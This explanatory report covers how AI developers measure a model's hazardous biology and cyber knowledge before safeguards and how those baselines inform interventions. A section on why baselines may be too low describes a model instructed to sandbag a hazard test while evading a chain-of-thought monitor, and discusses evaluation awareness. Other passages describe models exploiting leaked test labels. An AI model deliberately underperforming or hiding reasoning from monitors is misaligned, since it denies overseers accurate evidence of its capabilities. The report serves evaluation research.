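# Using baseline hazard assessments to choose among AI safety interventions

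## What a baseline hazard assessment is, and the five interventions it informs

A baseline hazard assessment measures what an AI language model knows and can do in a dangerous field, such as working with pathogens or exploiting software flaws, before its developer adds safeguards. Language models learn from enormous collections of text that include scientific papers, textbooks and online discussions about dangerous subjects, and a model that has absorbed enough of this material might help someone build a biological weapon. The developer learns from the assessment how serious this problem is in a particular model, and must then decide what to do about it.

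If the model turns out to know a great deal of hazardous biology, its developer has five possible interventions. Data filtering means training a new model from scratch on text that leaves out the hazardous material. Unlearning tries to erase the knowledge from the existing model, while refusal training teaches that model to decline dangerous requests. Classifiers are automatic detectors placed between the model and its users, and access restrictions limit the model to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. These interventions differ in cost, in how easily a determined person can undo them, and in how much legitimate work they obstruct. Developers often use several at once.

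The choice is difficult because the same knowledge serves good and bad ends. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) points out that the knowledge used to make vaccines overlaps with the knowledge used to make biological weapons, so a developer who withholds one withholds much of the other. Developers must also decide with incomplete evidence. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), the company switched on stronger protections against weapons-related help as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons, but it could no longer confidently rule that out.

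### The stages of a model's development

Each intervention applies at a particular stage of a model's development. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, lists these stages in order but notes that they overlap in practice.

Developers first collect and clean text. They then pretrain a model on billions or trillions of examples, using an algorithm that adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its internal parts influence one another. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has nearly all of the knowledge that the finished system will have, including hazardous knowledge. The base model is awkward to use because it tends to continue a user's text instead of answering it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities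 with token-level data filtering*, describe pretraining as giving a model its capabilities more or less indiscriminately, and later training as drawing them out in a form that people can use.

That later training has two purposes. Instruction training teaches the model to follow requests, using sample answers and rewards for good ones. Safety training teaches it which requests to decline. Developers can mix the two, but they can also produce a version with only instruction training, usually called a helpful-only model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes it as a version without any safeguards. A helpful-only model suits a baseline assessment because it can answer questions properly and has little tendency to refuse them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose member firms build the most advanced models, noted in its 2024 taxonomy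 of biological evaluations that developers run many of these tests at this stage, after post-training and before mitigations.

Before deployment, the developer combines the model with other software, such as a chat interface, web search and content filters. Most leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it privately and alter it.

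### Interventions that remove knowledge

Filtering removes hazardous text from the training data before pretraining starts. The developer runs the data through keyword lists, or through smaller models trained to recognise a certain kind of content, and discards whatever they flag. In biology, this might include detailed protocols for engineering pathogens, according to the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 taxonomy of safeguards. Because the model never sees the flagged text, a clever prompt can't retrieve it. Even with a very accurate filter, though, a model may infer a dangerous conclusion from harmless sources, and, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, a model connected to online search may look up the missing information.

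Timing is another problem with filtering, because a developer must choose it before the model exists. By the time a baseline assessment reveals the hazard, pretraining is over and filtering requires a second pretraining run. A developer can avoid this by planning ahead with a method such as the one Roland and colleagues propose, which confines hazardous knowledge to detachable parts of the model.

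Unlearning is a further round of training, much shorter than pretraining, that aims to erase a chosen body of knowledge from an existing model and leave the rest alone. One approach trains the model on new material that overwrites the old. Another changes how the model represents the hazardous subject internally, so that it can no longer use what it learned. Because unlearning comes after pretraining, a developer can choose it in response to a baseline, which is a major practical advantage over filtering. However, the knowledge may not really be gone. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, describes these methods as suppressing capabilities and lists their robustness as a persistent challenge. Someone with access to the weights may be able to restore the lost knowledge with a little extra training, which is a form of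 tampering. Unlearning is grouped with filtering because both aim to leave the model without the hazardous knowledge, but its results need checking case by case.

### Interventions that limit use

The other three interventions leave the knowledge in the model and try to control who gets it out.

In refusal training, which is part of safety training, developers write examples of dangerous requests paired with suitable refusals and train the model to imitate them, or they reward it for answers that human or AI judges prefer. Models can also be trained to give limited answers. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes training models to refuse openly harmful requests but to answer dual-use questions, such as those on virology or genetic engineering, at a high level and without the step-by-step detail a novice would need. Refusal training is familiar and comparatively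 cheap. It changes how the model responds but doesn't remove its knowledge, so a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards) can still reach that knowledge.

A classifier safeguard is a separate detector that developers add when they assemble the finished system. It monitors the user's messages, the model's replies, or the model's internal activity. If an exchange looks hazardous, the classifier may block it or hand the request to a less capable model, an arrangement called a fallback. At OpenAI, a blocked answer also triggers an automated review and sometimes a human one. Developers can update a classifier without retraining the main model. However, classifiers can miss a dangerous project that a user has split into many innocent-looking questions, and can block a virologist's ordinary work.

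Developers apply access restrictions at deployment. They may release a model to a small group before the general public, require proof of identity, or create access tiers, where different groups get the same model under different safeguards. For example, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable 5.1 is open to everyone with strict safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic relaxes some of those safeguards in Mythos 5.1 for people and organisations it has vetted. Like any identity check, these restrictions can cause delays, reduce privacy, be evaded with forged credentials, and exclude honest users who lack the required documents.

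The largest access decision is whether to publish the weights. A review of specialised biological models, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), calls access control the most consequential layer of protection because it determines whether the developer can enforce the later layers. For example, a person who has downloaded a model can run it without the classifier.

Filtering and unlearning remove hazardous knowledge from a model, so if they have worked, the changed model should score lower when the baseline test is repeated. Refusal training, classifiers and access restrictions limit the use of that knowledge and should leave the underlying score roughly unchanged. They alter the effort needed to reach the knowledge, and to measure that effort, a developer has to attack the safeguards and see how long they hold. Removing knowledge withholds it from vaccine researchers as well as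 terrorists, whereas restrictions on use can make exceptions for honest users.

### Knowledge, capability, uplift and risk

A high score on a biology test shows that a model can answer biology questions. Several steps lie between that ability and a danger to the public, and they are easy to conflate.

A retired locksmith who answers strangers' questions by telephone illustrates how knowledge, capability, uplift and risk differ. Knowledge is what the locksmith would get right in a quiz about locks. Capability, which Roland and colleagues define informally as the ability to perform a particular type of task, is more demanding. The locksmith would have to talk a caller through opening a particular jammed door, ask what happens when the key turns, and notice when the caller has gone wrong. Uplift is how much more callers achieve with the locksmith's help than with the manuals and videos they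 already have. Where a good video exists, even a brilliant locksmith adds little. Risk is the likelihood and severity of harm, in this case burglary. Much of it depends on factors other than the locksmith, such as how many callers are thieves rather than people who have locked themselves out, whether the thieves own tools, and whether the house has an alarm.

Evaluators of language models need a different kind of evidence at each step. Exam-style questions can test knowledge, while testing capability requires longer tasks in which the model has to plan, troubleshoot or use software. To measure uplift, researchers run a controlled study comparing the performance of a group that has the model with that of a group that has only, for example, the internet. No test of the model can establish risk, because risk depends on facts about attackers. Anthropic names three that its own text-based trials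 do not capture: tacit knowledge (practical skill that is hard to put into words), access to materials, and persistence. A baseline in the strict sense covers the first two steps, what the model knows and what it can do. Developers need further evidence or argument to make claims about uplift or risk.

The interventions also act on different steps. Filtering and unlearning reduce the model's knowledge, which lowers the steps that follow from it. Refusal training and classifiers leave that knowledge in place and try to reduce the uplift a malicious user can get. Restricting access mostly changes who uses the model, and so how likely its help is to reach someone who means harm.

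### Why a baseline includes harmless subjects

A useful baseline tests the model on three kinds of subject: hazardous ones, closely related beneficial ones such as immunology or vaccine design, and neutral ones such as history or mathematics. Testing only the hazardous subjects would give some indication of the danger, but not of how much removing it would weaken the model in the other subjects.

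Suppose a model scores 80% on hazardous virology, 85% on vaccine science and 90% on general subjects, and unlearning lowers the hazardous score to 40%. If the vaccine science score is still 85%, the developer has removed much of the hazardous knowledge with little loss of useful knowledge. If it has dropped to 50%, the model has become much less useful to medical researchers, and the developer may prefer a safeguard that leaves the knowledge in place. A fall in the general score would suggest that the procedure had damaged the model as a whole. Entanglement is the degree to which hazardous and useful knowledge disappear together, and a developer cannot detect it without the scores on benign subjects.

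Researchers who study removal use the same experimental design. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, divide their tests into a "forget domain", where they want performance to drop, and a "retain domain", where they want it to hold. Rathi and Radford use medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They then measure performance on biology, which is closest to medicine and should suffer first if the filter removes too much, and on unrelated academic writing as a further check.

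A safeguard that limits use, such as a classifier, does not make the model any worse at immunology, but it may prevent an immunologist from getting an answer. The developer can measure this effect by asking the finished system the same benign questions and counting how many it refuses or blocks. The baseline shows which of those questions the model could have answered.

### Safety policies and system cards

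Two kinds of document connect these measurements to decisions. The first is the developer's safety policy, which most companies call a framework. It commits the company in advance to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability, known as a capability threshold. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises not to release a model that has reached the "High" threshold until it is confident that it has sufficiently reduced the risks. This can mean delaying the release, limiting who may use the model or turning off some features.

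A system card is the public document in which a developer reports on a particular model, normally at release. Anthropic uses its cards to discuss a new model's capabilities, its safeguards and the company's deployment decisions. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports that cover all of its models together, and in each new card it explains whether the model changes the overall assessment in the latest report.

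A safety policy defines when a developer must act but leaves how to act much more open. The Frontier Model Forum observed in 2025 that its members' frameworks list general measures, such as refusal techniques and input and output monitoring, without specifying which suit biological risks. A company whose model has crossed a threshold must work that out itself, and outsiders can look for its reasoning mainly in the model's system card.

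## Measuring what a model knows before safeguards are added

To obtain a baseline, a developer chooses a version of the model, selects the tests, and decides how much help to give the model in answering them. The developer must then score any questions the model refuses, compare the result with the scores of human experts and earlier models, and state how uncertain the result is. Some of these choices can change a score by ten points or more, enough to put the same model above or below a threshold.

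### Choosing the version to test

A base model has had no training in refusal, but it can still fail a question whose answer it has learned. It tends to continue a text, so it might respond to a question about a failed experiment with three more such questions. It also lacks the later training that, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), teaches the company's models to reason at length before they reply. The problem is smallest for multiple-choice tests, where an evaluator can compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, and largest for tests that involve planning or using software. The base model is still useful for checking whether data filtering worked, because there has been no later training to obscure the result.

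A helpful-only model comes closest to what an attacker could get after defeating every safeguard. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* describes an early example, a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered biologically risky questions directly. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, calls such a version "railfree". A helpful-only model is trained differently from the released model, so its abilities may differ too. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and a helpful-only counterpart on predicting how small changes to a human protein affect its function. The ordinary version scored 0.40 and the helpful-only version 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. On a test about viruses entering animal cells, the helpful-only version scored slightly higher, 0.45 to 0.42. An evaluator looking for the limit of a model's ability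 should test both versions and use the higher score.

Evaluators can also switch off the classifiers and leave the model unchanged. In a test described in SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI disabled the filters that normally block hazardous queries. The model can still refuse because of its training, so this test shows how much protection refusal training provides without the classifiers. The score can serve as a baseline only if the evaluator corrects it for refusals.

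The production version of a model has every safeguard running, so testing it shows what an ordinary user can get but is a poor guide to what the model knows. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* found that a filter outside the model blocked GPT-5.5 on 40% of routine biology tasks. Filters can also change while the model stays the same. According to SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals on a set of hazardous questions rose by almost 30% over about three months because Google had added such a filter. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting these tests, warns that publishing only results from safeguarded models makes the models look less dangerous than they would be if someone found a jailbreak.

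### Choosing hazardous and benign tests

A test of general biology is a poor measure of a model's hazardous knowledge. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes between the two, defining hazardous biological knowledge as the detailed knowledge needed at a particular step in creating a biological threat, from the first idea to the release. OpenAI worked with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to build a test of hazardous knowledge, which has 60 four-option multiple-choice questions covering five stages of the process. The questions focus on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, where the answers are familiar mainly to people who have done the work.

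Many other tests are proxy benchmarks, which measure knowledge related to a hazard because testing the hazard itself would be dangerous. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote out 52 laboratory protocols that they had used, introduced realistic mistakes, and described the failed results. The model has to find the mistake. Someone making a weapon would need this skill, but graduate students in microbiology need it too.

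The benign tests should resemble the hazardous ones in everything except the hazard. If the hazardous test is multiple choice and the benign test involves interpreting photographs of experiments, a gap between the scores may only show that the model is bad at interpreting photographs. Existing tests seldom match this closely. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine laboratory tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026) presents tests of drug chemistry, genomics and laboratory work alongside the hazardous ones, but in different formats.

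SecureBio's BioTIER comes closer to a matched design. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes 542 prompts written by subject experts and sorted into three tiers: topics that should be restricted, topics suitable for verified researchers, and harmless or borderline biology that should be open to everyone. But BioTIER measures whether a model answers, not whether the answer is right, so a developer needs a separate test of how much useful biology the model knows.

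### Drawing out the model's full ability

Elicitation covers everything an evaluator does to get the best performance from a model, including better prompts, more time to reason, software tools, repeated attempts, and extra training. It can change results greatly. ARC Prize, which runs a reasoning benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses (the software that presents tasks to a model and manages its work). The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that the model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. An evaluator who used only ARC Prize's harness would have badly underestimated the model.

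A model may score low because it lacks the knowledge or because the test failed to draw it out. Evaluators can detect the second problem only if the score jumps when they change the prompt, the tools or the reasoning time, so they need to try several set-ups. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra and still described its results as a lower bound. For models with downloadable weights, developers may also fine-tune the model, as a determined attacker might.

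Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI's launch figures for GPT-6 Astra were the maximum scores at any reasoning effort. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told the magazine that rerunning tests under different conditions to raise scores is better for marketing. In a hazard assessment, the maximum is the more useful number because an attacker can also choose the best settings. Evaluators should still disclose how many settings they tried, since the highest of many noisy results tends to be a little too high.

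When a model attempts each question several times, an evaluator can average the scores, take the most frequent answer, or count the question as solved if any attempt succeeds. Taking the most frequent answer suits questions about biology, where a novice who receives several different answers can't easily tell which one is right. Counting any success suits many cybersecurity tasks, because an attacker can run the code and see whether it works.

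### Scoring refusals

Suppose a test has N questions, of which the model answers C correctly and refuses R. The evaluator can treat the refusals in three ways. The last column gives the result for a model that answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20.

| Treatment of refusals | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | C / N | 60% |
| Exclude them | C / (N − R) | 75% |
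| Count them as correct | (C + R) / N | 80% |

Counting refusals as wrong gives a lower bound on what a model knows, since it may know some of the answers it withheld, and counting them as correct gives an upper bound. OpenAI reports both, and its upper bound also gives credit for guarded replies that leave part of the question unanswered. A model that refused every question would have an upper bound of 100%, so the upper bound becomes less informative as refusals increase.

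Excluding refusals, as SecureBio does, produces a figure between the two. This method works well if the model would have done about as well on the refused questions as on the others. But models don't refuse at random, and the questions they refuse may be unusually hard or easy. In one SecureBio assessment, only Opus 4 and GPT 5.4 outscored a new model on two of the tests, and each had refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. They may have known more than the new model, or they may have refused the questions they would have got wrong, and too many answers are missing to tell which.

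### The GPT-Rosalind-6 biorisk test

OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, to approved organisations on 30 October 2026. It has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, with no additional training. The two products differ in which questions they will answer and who may use them, so comparing their scores shows unusually clearly how refusals affect a score.

Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) reports how both models did on the Gryphon test, which OpenAI also calls its biorisk knowledge test. Each model attempted every question 32 times, and OpenAI marked its most frequent answer. OpenAI treats a score of 80%, its indicative threshold, as a sign of "High" capability. The score credited to GPT-6 Astra comes from its system card, and the question counts were calculated from the percentages.

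| | GPT-Rosalind-6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | 9.4% | 29.2% |
| Score without credit for refusals | 78.3% (47 of 60) | 63.3% (38 of 60) |
| Score with credit for refusals | 85.0% (51 of 60) | 90.0% (54 of 60) |

GPT-Rosalind-6 scores one question below the threshold and GPT-6 Astra scores ten below, though both clear it if refusals receive credit. The two models have identical weights, so the nine-question gap between their scores without that credit can't reflect a difference in knowledge.

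GPT-6 Astra also has the higher credited score, even though it answered fewer questions. This is probably because it received full marks for refusing some questions that GPT-Rosalind-6 attempted and got wrong. GPT-6 Astra's two scores place its knowledge between 63.3% and 90.0%, while those of GPT-Rosalind-6 give a narrower range, from 78.3% to 85.0%. A developer who can test a version that refuses less will get a much better estimate of the same underlying knowledge.

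Adding the refusal rate to the uncredited score doesn't give the credited score. For GPT-Rosalind-6, 78.3% plus 9.4% is 87.7%, not 85.0%, and for GPT-6 Astra the sum is 92.5%, not 90.0%. The formula for crediting refusals assumes that each question has a single outcome, but here each has 32. The refusal rate appears to be a share of the 1,920 individual attempts, of which 180 refusals would be 9.4%. It can't be a share of the 60 questions, because five refused questions would be 8.3% and six would be 10%.

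Three imaginary questions show how the two measures come apart, if the scorer treats a refusal as one more possible answer:

- On the first question, the model refuses 8 times and answers correctly 24 times. It gets the mark with or without credit for refusals.
- On the second, it refuses 20 times and answers correctly 12 times. Refusal is the most frequent outcome, so the model gets the mark only if refusals earn credit.
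- On the third, it refuses 8 times and gives the same wrong answer 24 times. It gets no mark either way.

The model refused 36 of 96 attempts (37.5%), but crediting refusals raises its score by one question in three, or 33.3 points. If the refusals were spread differently, the increase could be larger than the refusal rate.

By the same reasoning, crediting refusals changed the mark on four questions for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 16 for GPT-6 Astra. Excluding those questions gives scores of 47 out of 56 (83.9%) for GPT-Rosalind-6 and 38 out of 44 (86.4%) for GPT-6 Astra. These scores are within three percentage points of each other, as one would hope for products with identical weights. After excluding refusals, SecureBio found similarly close scores on a virology test, about 59% to 62%, for four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra with different safeguards.

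### Comparing the score and reporting its uncertainty

To interpret a model's score, evaluators need to know how people do on the same questions. OpenAI bases its indicative thresholds for "High" biological capability on expert performance. For three of its tests, the threshold is roughly the 80th percentile of individual expert scores. For the Gryphon test, it is a consensus score based on the experts' most common answer to each question. GPT-6 Astra scored as follows.

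| Test | Threshold | Without credit for refusals | With credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Gryphon test | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Treating refusals differently changes the conclusion only on the Gryphon test. But the thresholds are rough. OpenAI recruited 12 experts for TroubleshootingBench, so the top fifth is two or three people, and a different 12 experts might have set a noticeably different threshold.

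Comparisons with earlier models require the same questions, tools and treatment of refusals. GPT-6 Astra refused notably more than its predecessors on some tests, and OpenAI attributed very large jumps in its reported scores mostly to safety training rather than new ability. Someone looking only at credited scores might have concluded that the model had suddenly learned a great deal of hazardous biology.

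Having only 60 questions also limits precision, because each is worth 1.7 percentage points. If the Gryphon questions are a random sample of those its creators might have written, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 87% around GPT-Rosalind-6's uncredited score and from 74% to 92% around its credited score. Both intervals include the 80% threshold, so neither score clearly places the model above or below it. Repeating each question 32 times reduces the randomness in the model's answers but can't make up for the small number of questions. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to publish a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs, along with the exact version tested, the safeguards that were active, and the elicitation methods.

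### Why a baseline may be too low

Besides weak elicitation and uncorrected refusals, a baseline may be too low because the model underperforms on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could do this by instructing it to underperform on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI then had another model check GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for signs of deliberate failure. When OpenAI had also told GPT-6 Astra to avoid detection, this monitor caught fewer than 11% of the model's deliberate failures, compared with nearly all of them for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's regular monitoring system caught almost none for either model.

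Both models were following instructions, so the experiment shows that they can hide knowledge but provides no evidence that GPT-6 Astra does so spontaneously. Still, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging. A score of 68.9% looks the same as a weaker model's honest result. An evaluator might suspect sandbagging if a model did worse than its predecessor for no apparent reason, or failed questions that it answered correctly in another setting.

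A model is more likely to distort a test if it can detect that it is being tested. Evaluators look for signs of this awareness in the chain of thought, such as text comparing a question to an exam or discussing how the answer will be graded. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, showed more of these signs than GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026). The commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, connects this with a slight fall in some of its biology scores and worries about sandbagging. Awareness alone doesn't establish sandbagging, and a small fall could also come from chance or additional refusals. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the absence of these signs doesn't rule out awareness.

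### Why a baseline may be too high

Contamination occurs when a model's training data included the test questions or similar ones, and the model then recalls an answer that it could not have worked out. ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit 41 publicly known flaws in a part of the Chrome browser. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort tested, and OpenAI suspected contamination. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw, and exploited that one instead.

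Evaluators usually check for contamination by writing new questions. OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench from flaws disclosed after GPT-6 Astra's training data ended, and the model succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, Infobae reports. The model scored 100% on the original test, but the difference doesn't measure contamination, because the original combines five attempts at each flaw and gives credit for partial progress. Biology evaluators often keep their questions private to prevent contamination, and OpenAI has never published the Gryphon test.

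Testing software can also leak hints about the answers. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to pick out the working designs from a group of five without knowing that only one worked. Some unfinished versions of the model inferred this from a label in the software that included "single_true". OpenAI found the leak, which a final score would not have revealed, by reading transcripts of the models' work. It has since retired the test.

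Web search similarly raises scores, because the model can look up what it doesn't know. SecureBio tested GPT-6 Astra on World Class Bio, which measures rare specialist knowledge, and OpenAI's system card originally reported a score of 61.6%. On 30 October 2026 OpenAI corrected this to 59.2%, because search had been on for GPT-6 Astra and off for the models it was compared with. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 67.6%, so the correction widened the gap between the two models from 6.0 points to 8.4.

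Testing a model with search enabled can be useful, since many users have search too. But a developer considering filtering or unlearning also needs the model's score without search, because neither method changes what is on the web.

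## Judging how much hazard a score represents

To judge danger from a test score, an evaluator needs an argument connecting the test to the work of making a weapon. Evaluators use four kinds of evidence: multiple-choice questions, harder practical questions, tasks that a model does alone, and trials in which people attempt something with the model's help. The kinds later in this list come closer to real misuse, but they take longer and cost more.

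On the simpler tests, an evaluator learns more from a low score than from a high one. Someone who can't name the parts of an engine probably can't repair it, but knowing the names isn't enough to make the repair.

### Multiple-choice questions

WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), the test on which OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, includes 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry. Its creators wanted to help researchers develop unlearning, so they covered a broad range of hazardous knowledge rather than practical laboratory skills. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) compare many of the questions to a science quiz.

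Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. If a model scores near that level after serious efforts to elicit its best performance, it probably lacks even basic textbook knowledge and adds little danger. A high score, such as GPT-6 Astra's 84.8%, is good evidence that a model has this knowledge, but very weak evidence that it could guide someone through an experiment.

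### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is much harder. It has 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. Many include images, and the test's authors tried to write questions whose answers are not on the internet.

The format is demanding too. According to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), the person or model sees between 4 and 10 statements and must identify every true one. Because each statement can be true or false, a random guess has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and a 1 in 1,024 chance with ten.

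This helps explain why the expert baseline is only 21.6%. About three dozen virologists took portions of the test that matched their specialities. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use the internet, but not AI or colleagues. (Other publications put the baseline at 22.1% or 22.2%.)

GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% in SecureBio's assessment, excluding refusals, almost three times the baseline for individual experts. It scored about the same on an updated version that SecureBio made more resistant to shortcuts, so test-taking tricks are a less likely explanation. The comparison with individual experts may still exaggerate the model's advantage. Hindustan Times reports that the latest models, which score 55% to 61%, are on a par with teams of the best virologists.

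A low VCT score would be reassuring about how much the model could help novices, because a model that can't diagnose a failed experiment can't replace the experienced colleague they lack. A high score makes it plausible that the model could fill that role. But an expert wrote each question in the correct terms and chose the relevant details, whereas a novice with a failed experiment has to notice those details first.

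### Agentic tasks

In an agentic test, the model completes a task with many steps, usually with software tools. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, it must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers. The railfree version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, sometimes exceeding the published results. Another test measures whether a model can evade the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. The railfree version scored 69.8% on that test, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8%.

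A high agentic score is strong evidence that the model can do a particular piece of computer work with little help, so a user needs less skill for that step. The score doesn't show whether the user could carry out the laboratory steps.

A low agentic score is harder to interpret than a low score on WMDP, because the model may have the knowledge but fail to apply it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked them to choose the next step. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, even though one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. A user who could supply such hints might get much more from the model than its score suggests. The criteria also reflect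 what the original laboratory decided, so an agent might lose marks for a different but sensible choice.

### Saturated tests and the case for precaution

Ho and Berg examined the biological risk evaluations of eight AI companies in June 2025. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the publicly described question sets were saturated, meaning that models were approaching perfect scores. Models had also passed the human experts on these sets, after mostly scoring below them in early 2023. A saturated test can't distinguish a model from a more capable successor. The VCT was not saturated at the time. Models have since scored far above its expert baseline, but a score of 61% still leaves room to measure improvement.

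Even an unsaturated test of this kind leaves out two obstacles that sceptics consider decisive. One is somatic tacit knowledge, the physical skill people acquire by doing experiments. The other is infrastructure, since a well-equipped virology laboratory is expensive and hard to assemble without attracting attention. Ho and Berg take both seriously but doubt that either is decisive. Expert virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles, and many people already have access to laboratories.

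They conclude that the evaluations don't provide strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but they think Anthropic's precautionary decision on Claude Opus 4 was largely justified. Developers argue that when the possible harm is catastrophic, failing to rule it out is reason enough to act. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* similarly advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they're urgently needed.

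This is a good argument for having some safeguards, but it doesn't much help a developer choose between them. If every leading model does well on every public test, the developer can't rule out danger for any of them and can no longer use the scores to tell whether a new model needs more protection than the last one.

### Trials of planning and problem-solving

The cheapest uplift trials take place entirely on computers. In one, Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans. The groups using Claude 4 models scored much higher than those with only the internet and made substantially fewer critical errors.

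Outsiders cannot easily tell how much danger this result represents. Ho and Berg point out that Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was five times the internet group's performance, which the company set at 25%. That puts the threshold at 125%, and Anthropic had not said whether its scale went that high.

Zhang and colleagues tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, roughly a 3.5-fold increase. The paper's headline figure, that AI users were 4.16 times more accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), is a ratio of odds. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one.

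Their VCT results show how much of a model's ability can be lost when a novice uses it:

| Who answered | VCT score |
|---|---|
| Novices with the internet | 5.1% |
| Expert virologists with the internet | 21.6% |
| Novices with mid-2025 AI models | 27.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra alone | about 61% |

Part of the gap between the last two rows comes from progress in the models, since GPT-6.2 Astra is more than a year newer than those the novices used. But Zhang and colleagues also found that models of the same period often did better alone than with a novice. The novice scores come from only ten people, and the researchers alternated them between the two conditions instead of assigning them at random.

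Uplift also depends on what the comparison group has. On one long virology problem, everyone received the key scientific paper, and the AI users did no better than the others (53.4% against 58.2%). The researchers suspect the paper already supplied the information that AI would otherwise have helped people find.

### The 2025 laboratory trial

Few trials have tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot with eight participants and found no uplift, but the protocols were basic and both groups did surprisingly well. For the largest trial, in the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

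The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The AI group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no protocols, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

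The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives a risk ratio of 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

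The AI group did better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the difference was significant, at 79.7% compared with 62.5%. The AI group also had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of 22 intermediate steps.

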